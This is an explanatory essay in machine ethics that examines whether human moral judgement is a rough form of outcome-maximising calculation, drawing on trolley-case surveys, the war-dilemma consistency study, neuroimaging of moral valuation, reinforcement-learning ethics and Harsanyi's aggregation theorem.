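# Human Moral Judgement and Outcome-Maximising Procedures in Machine Ethics

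## What an outcome-maximising procedure is and what continuity with it would mean

Machine ethics, a field spanning computer science and philosophy, studies how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. One of its oldest proposals is the outcome-maximising procedure, which gives every possible outcome a number and selects the action with the highest expected number. Some human moral judgement looks like a rough version of this procedure. For example, a doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients will ask which patient it would help more. Other judgements look quite different, as when someone keeps a promise to a friend who has since died, even though breaking it would leave nobody worse off.

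Continuity is the claim that human moral judgement differs from an outcome-maximising procedure only in degree: people are less precise, consider fewer outcomes and work more slowly. If this is true, the task of someone building a machine that makes moral choices is to find the scores people already assign to outcomes, remove the errors and run the calculation faster. When the machine and a person disagreed, we should usually presume the machine was right, as we would with a calculator and mental arithmetic. If continuity is false, a machine could maximise flawlessly and still make moral mistakes that more precision would not fix.

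### The steps of the procedure

The computer scientist James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), listed what a robot would need to reason about consequences: a description of its situation, and ways to generate possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and evaluate the result. The full procedure has five steps.

1. List the options.
2. Predict the outcomes each option could have, with a probability for each.
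3. Score each outcome for every person it affects.
4. Combine the scores into one number per option.
5. Choose the option with the highest number.

In symbols, the expected value of an action *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and V(*o*) is its value. For V, Gips gave the general form Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, in which *p*ᵢ is the good or harm that comes to person *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight that person carries. An egoist has a weight of 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian weights everyone equally. Someone worried about justice might give the worst-off a higher weight, and most people, Gips suspected, give more weight to those they know.

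Suppose a lifeboat has fuel for one trip. To the north is a lone swimmer, whom the crew has a 90% chance of saving. To the south is a raft with five people, and the crew has a 50% chance of saving all five and otherwise saves nobody. If every life saved has a weight of 1, going north has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, going south has 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and staying in harbour has 0. The boat therefore goes south, and would do so unless the chance of saving the raft fell below 18%. If the swimmer is the skipper's daughter and the skipper gives her a weight of 3, the score for going north becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the boat goes north. The method is the same in both versions, and the only moral difference between them is the weight given to the swimmer.

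### Moral theories and the trolley cases

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism is the form of it on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, with everyone's welfare counted equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic version, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick defended, into eleven claims. These include the claims that only pleasure and pain have value in themselves, that the value of an outcome is some function of the values of its parts, and that only the best option is right. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so an objection to adding up welfare, for example, does not refute kinds of consequentialism that don't add it up.

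Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are required or forbidden for reasons other than the goodness of their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on the most familiar versions, a person may not commit a forbidden act even to stop others from committing several acts of the same kind. A prohibition that holds even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome is called a constraint. Contractualism is the family of views on which right acts are those allowed by principles people could agree to or could not reasonably reject. Its best-known recent defender is T. M. Scanlon. A contractualist considers the objections each person could raise to a principle, and need not add anything up.

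Philosophers and psychologists often use two imaginary cases to compare these theories. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gives both in their now-standard form, building on an earlier case by Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. If only the number of deaths matters, the cases are identical, since each trades one life for five. Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she had asked thought it impermissible to push the man.

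Larger samples are less unanimous. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The visitors chose to take part, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men, so neither percentage measures world opinion. The evidence for a gap between the two cases is much stronger, because the gap ran in the same direction in all 42 countries. A procedure that scored only the number of deaths would treat the two cases the same.

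### Three claims under one name

Whether that gap counts against continuity depends on what continuity means, and the word covers three claims that people often run together.

The as-if claim is that human moral judgements fit some utility function, meaning that an observer could assign each option a number so that the favoured option always had the highest. The mechanism claim is that the mind actually reaches its judgements by predicting outcomes, scoring them and combining the scores. The justification claim is that a moral judgement is justified only to the extent that it comes close to selecting the best outcome.

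The as-if claim is easy to satisfy. A soap film on a wire frame takes a shape that minimises its surface area, though nobody supposes that it calculates. Half of the people in the footbridge experiment are just as easy to accommodate, because the observer can give "I push a man to his death" an enormous negative score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have argued that moves of this sort can put any plausible moral theory into consequentialist form, in which case calling a theory consequentialist is not very informative. If a woman lives strictly by her grandmother's rulebook, which has exactly one answer for every situation and never contradicts itself, her judgements fit a function. But she reaches them by looking up the rule, so the mechanism claim is false of her. If the rules are good, they may be good because they respect people and not because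 of what they bring about.

The as-if claim can still fail, because it requires consistent judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) cites experiments in which the order of hypothetical cases affected people's judgements about them, including those of professional philosophers. A function could fit these judgements if it took the order of the cases as an input, but then it would no longer be scoring outcomes.

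Inconsistency of this kind is compatible with the mechanism claim. A person might estimate and add up the harms on every occasion, yet give too much weight to whichever harm came first in the story, so that the totals vary and no stable function fits them. Even a correct total would not settle what is right. Thomson describes a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for his organs. Someone who agrees with her that this is impermissible can accept that the surgeon has added correctly. Whether minds do work by adding is a question for psychology. According to one influential account, the dual-process model, quick emotional responses operate alongside slower reasoning.

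The classical utilitarians cared about the justification claim but openly doubted the mechanism. Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out his calculation before every moral judgement. Mill conceded that people generally cannot do the sums, but was reassured that experience had taught them secondary principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility to the laws of physics, which govern where a golf ball goes even though a golfer can hit it well without calculating forces. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is how someone chooses what to do. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the simplest version of act-consequentialism as using expected value for both, but a consequentialist need not hold that version. Even if human moral judgement were an inconsistent set of habits,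 with no underlying function and no calculation, a utilitarian could still grade it by how near it came to the best outcome.

Deontologists reject that grading. As Gips describes the dispute, utilitarians sometimes treat moral rules as shortcuts that approximate a longer calculation, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the calculation would show. A machine with a good enough forecast improves on a rule against killing by breaking it when killing would produce a better outcome, if the rule is only a shortcut. If it is a constraint, the machine does wrong however good its forecast. No experiment on how people think could decide between the two positions, although experiments bear directly on the as-if and mechanism claims.

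If the as-if claim is true, there is a function for the machine to learn, though it may be very complicated. If the mechanism claim is also true, that function has a familiar structure that includes outcomes and scores. Only the justification claim gives a builder a reason to let the machine overrule the people it learned from.

### From Bentham's sum to reinforcement learning

Gips doubted that consequentialist theories are the most scientific and the easiest to put into a robot, as they appear to be, because nobody knew how to predict people's happiness in units that one could add or even compare. A list of moral rules seemed more promising to him, provided that someone could work out what to do when the rules conflict.

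*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that computed the total Bentham had described. For each action and each person affected, the user entered how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be, on a five-point scale from 2 to −2, and how likely it was, which the program converted to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplied each pair of numbers and added the products for each action. Cancelling a holiday to nurse a sick friend would score 1.1 if it was very likely to be very pleasant for the friend (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) and somewhat likely to be somewhat unpleasant for a partner (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5).

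Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person given the same data, and perhaps better, because a programmer can make it do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible action. They still abandoned the theory, writing that most ethicists think it conflicts with intuition because it could permit killing one person to save five. Their next program used a list of several distinct duties.

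Others kept the theory and gave up the intuition. In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) imagined two networked self-driving cars, one carrying five people and about to be hit, the other carrying one. The second car drives itself off the road to make room for the first, and Della Foresta holds that it is obliged to. Della Foresta also argues that a machine would compute utility more reliably than "human moral arithmetic" and would always have a definite answer. That phrase assumes the mechanism claim, that people are doing arithmetic, and treating greater accuracy as moral improvement assumes the justification claim as well. The point about definite answers is weakened by the fact that JEREMY could return a tie, and any tie-breaking rule would have to come from outside the calculation.

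By 2020 much of the discussion had moved to reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by reward. At each step the system, or agent, takes an action in its current state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. By trial and error it learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected total of future rewards. In a common version this total is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer supplies or learns the reward function, and the algorithm maximises the expected total.

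Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argued that reinforcement learning is utilitarianism in mathematical form. On this view, reward corresponds to pleasure, estimates of future reward correspond to judgements about future good, and the goal in both cases is to maximise. A reinforcement learner is therefore akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who asks of each act whether it will produce the most pleasure. The two are alike in form but differ in what they maximise. A utilitarian must count everyone's welfare, whereas a reinforcement learner maximises whatever its designer has chosen to reward, which might be honest answers or points in a game. Roff concedes part of this, calling the design of the reward a normative choice and observing that the learner has no moral feelings and is not social to begin with.

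Roff also held that the criterion and the decision procedure coincide in reinforcement learning. This is true of training but less clearly true of the trained system. A policy can map a state directly to an action without predicting outcomes or adding up their values at the moment of choice. In that case, even the machine satisfies the as-if claim but not the mechanism claim.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued more cautiously that it will probably be easier to align reward-maximising systems with moral theories that share their structure, as consequentialist theories do. Rights are harder to fit because they are claims that cannot easily be added up. The most promising technique for them at the time was optimisation within fixed limits, but designers had to specify the limits completely in advance, and systems then kept to them only approximately.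 Gabriel thought Kantian and contractualist theories harder still, because they require an agent to understand what a reason is and test it hypothetically, which was well beyond most artificial agents of the day. Gabriel concluded that builders should not assume they can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like afterwards. This conclusion does not depend on the point about understanding reasons, which has since been weakened by language models that discuss reasons at length.

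Later writers have mostly kept the contrast. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning (2025)* again pairs utilitarianism with reward functions and says that deontology, with its absolute boundaries, calls for a different architecture. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, report that reinforcement learning has become a trend in machine ethics and that its users typically overlook moral philosophy. They examine "Cake or Death", an early toy problem by Abel and colleagues. The agent is uncertain whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake, for a reward of 1, or to kill three of them, for a reward of 3, and its best policy is to ask a companion before acting. Abel and colleagues took this to show that the agent can find the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik reply that, by the model's standard, killing is the morally best act whenever the companion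 says "kill".

Their more general objection is that moral reasons come in different kinds, and a single reward number can represent only one kind. In their example, a person breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. Saving the child was right, but the person still owes the friend an apology because of the promise. Once the two considerations are combined into one total, the total alone cannot show that there was a promise.

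## Weighing conflicting moral values on one scale

An outcome-maximising procedure reduces everything that matters about an option to one number. Human judgement can resemble this only if people will give up some of one moral value for enough of another. They plainly do so in small matters, as when they tell a white lie to spare a friend's feelings or miss a child's football match to finish work that colleagues depend on. According to one prominent theory, however, people are mentally unable to make such a trade when it requires harming an innocent person.

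### The dual-process model

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist at Harvard, developed the dual-process model from studies of trolley cases. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the model, calls it perhaps the most influential theory of moral reasoning to come out of research on such dilemmas. In this model, quick, effortless, unconscious processing typically leads to deontological judgements, and slow, effortful, conscious processing typically leads to consequentialist ones. As *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* explains, a judgement counts as deontological here if rights or duties justify it more naturally than consequences do, so someone can make one without having heard of deontology.

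In the footbridge case, the thought of pushing the man sets off what Greene calls an alarm bell, an emotional response equivalent to the command "do not harm". Slower reasoning compares five deaths with one and favours pushing. *Beyond Trolleyology* lists the evidence that researchers usually cite for this account: time pressure and distracting tasks interfere with utilitarian judgements, and the two kinds of judgement are associated with activity in different brain areas.

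Some of this evidence is weak. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, points out that utilitarian judgements no longer took longer when studies used better-controlled materials. He adds that in one experiment a distracting task slowed these judgements but did not make them less common. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region linked to social emotion, is associated with more utilitarian judgements, but this supports only the model's claim about emotion, not its claim about reasoning. Greene no longer claims that one response is faster, but still holds that different processes produce the two.

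Greene and the psychologist Fiery Cushman made a further claim, which matters most for continuity. In most conflicts, such as a choice between a cheaper flat and a shorter commute, people weigh one consideration against the other. Cushman and Greene proposed that the mind instead treats the alarm bell as a "non-negotiable" demand, which no number of lives can outweigh. People then feel that one answer to the footbridge case is right even though the other seems right to them, and no compromise can satisfy both responses. If this is correct, there is no exchange rate between harming and saving for a machine to learn. Cushman and Greene acknowledged that the idea was speculative and asked for someone to test it.

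### The war dilemma

Trolley cases cannot test whether people weigh conflicting moral values on one scale, because they offer only two options and so force everyone to an extreme. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) devised a dilemma with options in between for *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. Country A is certain to win a war against Country B, whose rulers started it against the wishes of their own civilians. If A fights on conventionally, six million soldiers will die, all conscripts and about half from each side. If A bombs B's cities and kills four million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also bomb less, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The respondent, who belongs to neither country, chooses the combination of deaths that feels morally right.

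The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online, who each answered 21 such scenarios in each of two frames. The number of soldiers at risk varied from two to seven million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Everyone answered the baseline frame, in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war. For the second frame, 845 people read that the civilians had supported the war, and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered.

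In at least one frame, 71% of respondents chose a compromise between sparing civilians and saving soldiers. If the ban on harm were non-negotiable, they would have spared every civilian or, when reasoning overrode the ban, saved every soldier. Accidental choices cannot explain the compromises, because 85% of those who chose one in a given frame did so at least three times across the 15 scenarios, out of 21, that offered a middle option. People also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

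The format may have encouraged compromise, since listing options between two extremes can make the middle ones look reasonable. The question was also about what a foreign government should do, and someone who would refuse to kill personally might still advise a general on how many bombs to drop. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that nobody can ever weigh a moral ban against other values, but weaker evidence about what people would be willing to do themselves.

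### Testing for consistency

People who compromise often might still do so haphazardly, so Guzmán and colleagues checked whether each person's answers were consistent, using a test from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Anyone who picks *x* when *y* is available reveals that they rank *x* at least as high as *y*. A person violates GARP if their choices reveal, directly or through a chain of other options, both that *x* is at least as good as *y* and that *y* is strictly better than *x*.

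Two scenarios from Guzmán and colleagues are enough to produce a violation. The pair (1, 4) stands for an outcome that spares one million civilians and saves four million soldiers.

1. In the first scenario, a woman chooses (0, 6) when (1, 4) was available, so she ranks (0, 6) at least as high as (1, 4). Since (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), which saves a million fewer soldiers, she must rank (0, 6) above (1, 3).
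2. In the second scenario, more soldiers are at risk and she chooses (1, 3) when (0, 7) was available. Since (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), she must rank (1, 3) above (0, 6).

The two rankings contradict each other, so no function that gives a higher number to outcomes with more survivors could fit both choices. This reasoning assumes that saving more lives is always better. Without some such assumption, no choices could fail the test, because a person who thought all outcomes equally right could choose anything without contradiction.

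A respondent could commit up to 152 violations across the 21 scenarios, and simulated agents that chose at random had a median of 61. The table gives the share of each group with no violations, as a range over the three frames.

| Group | No violations |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 71–78% |
| Respondents who chose compromises | 58–64% |
| Simulated: consistent except for one random slip | 36–39% |
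| Simulated: consistent extreme choices with random compromises added | 39–54% |
| Simulated: follow the average response to incentives, otherwise random | 0–1% |
| Simulated: choose at random | 0–1% |

The top row slightly overstates people's consistency because it includes 367 respondents who gave the same extreme answer in all 42 scenarios, which cannot produce a violation. The people who compromised are a harder test, but most of them also had no violations, and about 90% had seven or fewer. Their median number of violations stayed at or near zero however many compromises they made, whereas the simulated agents with random compromises did much worse at the numbers of compromises that made consistency hardest.

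### The rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues next estimated the function that best fitted the average answers. They call it a rightness function, because "utility" is too easily confused with utilitarianism. With *c* for civilians spared and *s* for soldiers saved, it is

v(*c*, *s*) = α^(1/σ) *c*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) *s*^((σ−1)/σ)

Here α is the weight on civilian lives, between 0 and 1. The other parameter, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the preferred mix shifts when the exchange rate between the two kinds of life changes. In the baseline frame α was 0.61 and σ was very close to 2. Setting σ to exactly 2 turns the powers into square roots:

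v(*c*, *s*) = √(0.61*c*) + √(0.39*s*)

Because of the square roots, each additional million lives of one kind adds less to the score than the previous million, so a mixture of the two kinds scores higher than either kind alone.

In the scenario with six million soldiers and four million civilians at risk, the available outcomes lie on the line *s* = 6 − 1.5*c*, in millions. Sparing one more civilian means saving 1.5 fewer soldiers. Rightness is therefore highest where one more civilian adds 1.5 times as much rightness as one more soldier, which gives √(0.61/*c*) = 1.5 × √(0.39/*s*). This simplifies to *s* ≈ 1.44*c*, which meets the line at about 2.0 million civilians spared and 2.9 million soldiers saved. The respondents chose from five rounded options, which have the following scores under the function.

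| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Total deaths (millions) | Rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.53 |

The option with the fewest deaths has the lowest score on the fitted function. A machine that minimised deaths would choose it and bomb all four million civilians. The best option on the function kills half as many civilians, but a million more people die in total.

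The weights also depended on the history of the war. The weight on civilians rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. In the same scenario, these weights would spare about 2.9 million and 1.6 million civilians respectively. Most individuals moved in the same direction as the average. 69% never chose to kill more civilians when the civilians had opposed the war than when they had supported it, and never let more soldiers die when the soldiers were conscripts than when they were volunteers. Fewer than 1% of the simulated agents that followed average incentives were this consistent.

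The fitted function describes an average, which can mislead readers about individuals. If half the respondents had spared every civilian and the other half none, the average would be a compromise that nobody chose. The consistency results are better evidence about how individuals think, because they come from each person's own answers.

Someone who never compromises may also be maximising. Suppose a man's function is 0.61*c* + 0.39*s*, without the square roots. He will spare every civilian as long as each civilian death saves fewer than 0.61/0.39 ≈ 1.56 soldiers, and will spare none once it saves more. He appears to switch between deontology and utilitarianism, though he applies the same weights throughout.

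### Greene's reply

Greene responded in a 2023 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, arguing mainly that his theory leaves room for compromises. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he argued that the model can respond to moral incentives and cited a later version in which the brain combines an emotional aversion with a utilitarian assessment.

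Cosmides and colleagues, the original experiment's team plus one new member, replied that Greene had not addressed their central result. They argued that a model can easily allow for compromises, but that making a long series of compromises that respects GARP requires a mechanism that finds the best available option each time, and no version of the dual-process model contains one. They also called the later version too vague to test because it does not specify how many civilians should die when aversion and assessment conflict.

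Greene's defence requires giving up the claim that mattered for continuity, that the alarm acts as a ban. If the mind can weigh the alarm against lives saved, the alarm is only a heavy consideration. His critics also overstate their case when they write that no version of the model could explain the results. The fitted function is a sum of two terms, one for civilians and one for soldiers. An emotional process could supply the first and a reasoned process the second, and choices that maximised the sum would still satisfy GARP. Such a theory would need an extra step to compare the totals, but it would still be a dual-process theory.

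### From consistent choices to a maximising mind

Economists who use GARP usually claim only that people behave as if they were maximising something. Guzmán and colleagues go further by proposing that the mind contains three unconscious subsystems. One builds the rightness function, another represents the available options, and the third picks the option with the highest score. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the as-if claim.

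Their main argument is that other explanations would make consistency too difficult. They say that to satisfy GARP by conscious reasoning, a person would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between outcomes and check every new choice against them. But choices made by some very simple rules satisfy GARP without any checking. Suppose a woman always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers, which she can do without remembering her earlier answers or maximising a function in her head. In the scenario above she picks two million and three million, the same option that the fitted function ranks first. Where every point on the line is available, she chooses exactly as someone maximising *c* × *s* would, so her choices are always consistent.

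The respondents cannot all have been splitting the difference, because they saved a larger share of soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But a slightly more complex rule that raises the share in this way would also pass the test if someone applied it consistently. The simulated agents that followed incentives and failed were not applying any rule consistently, because the researchers had drawn each agent's answer to each scenario separately from the pool of all respondents. Each agent therefore combined the views of up to 21 people. Their failure shows that individuals are more consistent than agents assembled from many people's answers, but it does not show that individuals maximise.

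Passing GARP also does not show whether someone gives a value heavy weight or treats it as a constraint. A pacifist who thinks bombing civilians is always forbidden will spare every civilian all 21 times and pass perfectly, as will someone who is indifferent to soldiers. It also does not show whether people refuse even the first unit of harm, or whether they are weighing outcomes at all rather than asking what both sides could agree to. The scenarios involved no uncertainty, so the results have no bearing on the axioms of expected utility, which concern choices under risk.

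Consistent choices also do not show what a person is maximising. Utility in this technical sense only ranks options, and does not measure happiness or how much better one option is than another. A utilitarian counting lives would have maximised *c* + *s* by bombing every civilian in every scenario, which most respondents did not do.

How long a function lasts also matters to someone building a machine. Guzmán and colleagues describe rightness functions as temporary, with the mind constructing one for each situation and then discarding it. An outcome-maximising procedure normally uses the same V for every situation. It could still reproduce the answers in the war dilemma if V took into account who had volunteered and who had supported the war, as well as who died. But the experiment varied only two such facts, and in ordinary life many others might change the weights, such as an old promise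 or a past injury. The as-if claim therefore has good support within one well-defined problem, but much less support when extended to a single function covering all of morality.

### Moral and financial value in the brain

If people's behaviour is consistent with more than one mechanism for weighing moral values, brain imaging might narrow down the possibilities. Many neuroscientists think the brain values food, money, praise and other goods in a "common currency", a shared set of neural signals that makes different options comparable. If moral values used the same signals, it would be easier to believe that the mind puts them on one scale.

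Shenhav and Greene reported evidence of this kind in 2010. They found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is also involved in valuing money, tracked the expected value of moral options, meaning the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, object that this quantity is the same for everybody. Brain activity that tracks a 50% risk to ten lives does not necessarily show how much a person cares about those lives.

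To measure individual values, Ugazio and colleagues gave 25 students in Zurich two tasks with the same structure. In the financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to six months. In the moral task, they decided whether to end the life support of a coma patient whose organs could save up to ten other people. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to that of a serial killer. The researchers modelled both tasks with one kind of formula,

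subjective value = amount / (1 + *K* × discounting factor)

where the amount was francs or lives. The discounting factor was the student's own sense of how long the delay was or of how deserving the patient was, and *K* was a constant that differed from person to person.

The formula fitted both sets of choices very well, but a student's *K* for money did not predict that student's *K* for lives. In the scans, financial values correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, while the value of not harming the patient correlated with activity elsewhere, including the right temporo-parietal junction, which other research links to thinking about other people. Signals for the number of lives saved were not distinctively moral. Ugazio and colleagues concluded that the brain values lives and money on at least partly separate scales.

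Larger reviews have found similar locations for the activity. In *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, Ambrase, Müller and colleagues (2024) combined many imaging experiments and found that moral cues engage a network for social cognition, while risk and ambiguity engage networks for attention and for detecting what is important. This difference may be due more to the subject matter than to the method of valuation, because a dilemma about a patient involves other people, while a choice between sums of money doesn't have to. Ugazio and colleagues concede that their own tasks differed in this way.

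Brain location is only limited evidence for or against continuity, because separate areas can use the same method and a single area could use two different ones. A bank, for example, can keep its dollar and euro accounts in different buildings and use the same arithmetic for both.

Experiments that make people trade directly between morality and money get closer to the calculation itself. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe studies in which volunteers chose between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of painful electric shocks, to themselves or to a stranger. The model that best fitted their choices gives the more harmful option the value

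V = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

where Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks, and κ is a measure of how much the person minds causing pain. On average, κ was higher for the stranger's pain than for the volunteer's own. People wanted more money to shock somebody else than to be shocked themselves.

Yu and colleagues point out that κ is only an exchange rate between money and another person's pain, so a high κ could mean either that the pain counts for more or that money earned by causing it counts for less. The brain scans supported the second explanation. In people who most preferred being shocked to shocking others, the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network, responded less to money made from the stranger's pain, while no brain area showed a matching difference in its response to the pain itself.

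Both explanations fit these choices, but they lead to different predictions when no money is involved. If a stranger's pain weighs more with people than their own, they should still volunteer for shocks to spare the stranger, but if their reason is that the money is tainted, they might not. A machine that had learned κ correctly from thousands of these choices could therefore still be wrong about what people would do without the money.

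### Whether calculation deserves more trust

Greene also draws a moral conclusion from the dual-process model. According to Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*, he compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic presets and a manual mode. Presets work well for the scenes their makers had in mind. In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski distinguish two arguments Greene has made for relying on manual mode, which he associates with consequentialist judgement.

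Greene first argues that personal force, as when someone pushes a victim with their own muscles, strongly influences deontological judgements in trolley cases. He considers personal force morally irrelevant, so he infers that those judgements are at least somewhat unreliable. He also argues that we should trust our consequentialist judgements more than our deontological ones on unfamiliar moral problems, because the presets had no chance to adapt to them.

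Peter Singer, a leading utilitarian, made a related argument in 2005. He suggested that pushing a man may horrify us more than throwing a switch because, for most of human evolution, people could hurt each other only at close quarters. He saw no reason why it should matter morally whether a method of killing is ancient or modern.

If these arguments work, they support the justification claim, and with it the case for letting a machine overrule people's intuitions.

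The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that the neuroscience adds nothing to Greene's argument. To get from "personal force affects this judgement" to "this judgement is unreliable", Greene needs the premise that personal force does not matter morally. A brain scan cannot establish that premise, which itself rests on a moral intuition. Berker is right about the premise, but psychology may still help in a smaller way. Most people would agree that the use of muscles is morally irrelevant, and many have no idea that it affects their judgements. An experiment can show that they rely on a factor they would reject.

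However, such an experiment discredits only a fairly narrow set of judgements. Kahane notes that in Greene's later work the response depends on personal force combined with an intention to harm, and many people think on reflection that intention matters. Criminal law treats a deliberate killing as worse than an accidental one. Many other deontological judgements involve no force, such as the judgement that one should keep a promise to a friend who has died. Singer's evolutionary argument, by contrast, proves too much, because our concern for other people's suffering presumably evolved as well, and utilitarians need that concern.

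Kahane's own objection is that most of the judgements Greene calls utilitarian are not utilitarian. When a survey offers both options, the minority who would push the man almost always say that pushing is permissible rather than required. Act-utilitarianism always requires the best available act, so if pushing is best, it cannot be merely permissible. These people seem to reason that they have some duty to save lives and that saving five is enough to make the sacrifice acceptable. Kahane also doubts that they aim to produce as much good as possible, and predicts that few would push the man to save only two people or to make many people much happier.

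He also argues that effortful thought helps people reach any conclusion that goes against their intuitions, not just utilitarian ones. A deontological example is Kant's view that one must not lie, even to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding. An imaging study by Kahane and colleagues found that counterintuitive judgements had similar neural correlates whether they were utilitarian or deontological.

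The war dilemma also weakens the camera analogy, though less than it first appears. Guzmán and colleagues asked people for their feelings, and the answers adapted to new exchange rates and to facts about consent more smoothly than we would expect from a fixed preset. But the researchers did not observe whether the answers were intuitive. They inferred this because consistent answers are hard to reach by reasoning, but a person who deliberately split the difference could have reached them easily.

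Greene's point about unfamiliar problems is harder to answer, since an instinct shaped by fistfights may well be a poor guide to drone strikes. But calculating outcomes is also difficult for unfamiliar problems, because it depends on forecasts, which are least reliable when nothing similar has happened before. The first officials to decide whether to release a new pesticide had neither trustworthy instincts about it nor a record of its effects to use in a calculation.

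## Adding up harms and benefits across people

In 1990 a state commission in Oregon ranked the treatments that Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, might pay for. It ranked them by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a unit equal in value to one year of full health. Capping a tooth ranked above surgery for appendicitis, which can kill. *Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve, 2018) describes the public outrage that led Oregon to abandon the ranking.

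The commission combined different people's scores into one total, as an outcome-maximising procedure does. This is called aggregation, and it allows many small benefits to outweigh a large one. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) give an example. Suppose an otherwise healthy person loses a thousandth of a QALY each year to a mild ailment from the age of 20 to 80, or 0.06 QALYs in all. Someone who dies at 20 loses 60 QALYs, so 1,000 mild cases equal one death. A Norwegian committee proposed giving three times as much weight to people with large health burdens, which would raise the number to 3,000. Enough mild cases will still outweigh a death, however large the weight.

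In the war dilemma, people traded lives for lives, so the harm to each person was equally serious. Adding up harms and benefits is more controversial when one person stands to lose far more than anyone on the other side.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts three premises has to add.

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, so a utility function *u* represents them.
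2. The preferences of an impartial observer, who judges on behalf of everyone, obey the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer.

It follows that the observer's utility function is a weighted sum,

W = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ

give or take a constant. If the observer also prefers a prospect whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

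Two people and two coin tosses are enough to show where the plus sign comes from. Let W(*x*, *y*) be the observer's utility when Ann's utility is *x* and Ben's is *y*, with W(0, 0) set to 0. In one toss, heads gives (*x*, 0) and tails gives (0, *y*). In the other, heads gives (*x*, *y*) and tails gives (0, 0). Ann has a half chance of *x* in both, and Ben has a half chance of *y* in both, so neither has a preference. The observer must therefore be indifferent too, which means that

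½W(*x*, 0) + ½W(0, *y*) = ½W(*x*, *y*)

Doubling both sides gives W(*x*, *y*) = W(*x*, 0) + W(0, *y*). The value of the outcome for the pair is its value for Ann plus its value for Ben.

The premises rule out preferring equality when it makes no difference to anyone's own prospects. Of the same two tosses, one always leaves either Ann or Ben with nothing, while the other always treats them alike. Each person's prospects are the same under both, but an observer who dislikes inequality would prefer the toss that treats them alike. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If Ann and Ben both need a kidney and there is only one, a sum gives the same score to handing it to Ann as to tossing a coin for it, though most people think the coin is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that unfair treatment is itself a harm and belongs in the score of the person who suffers it.

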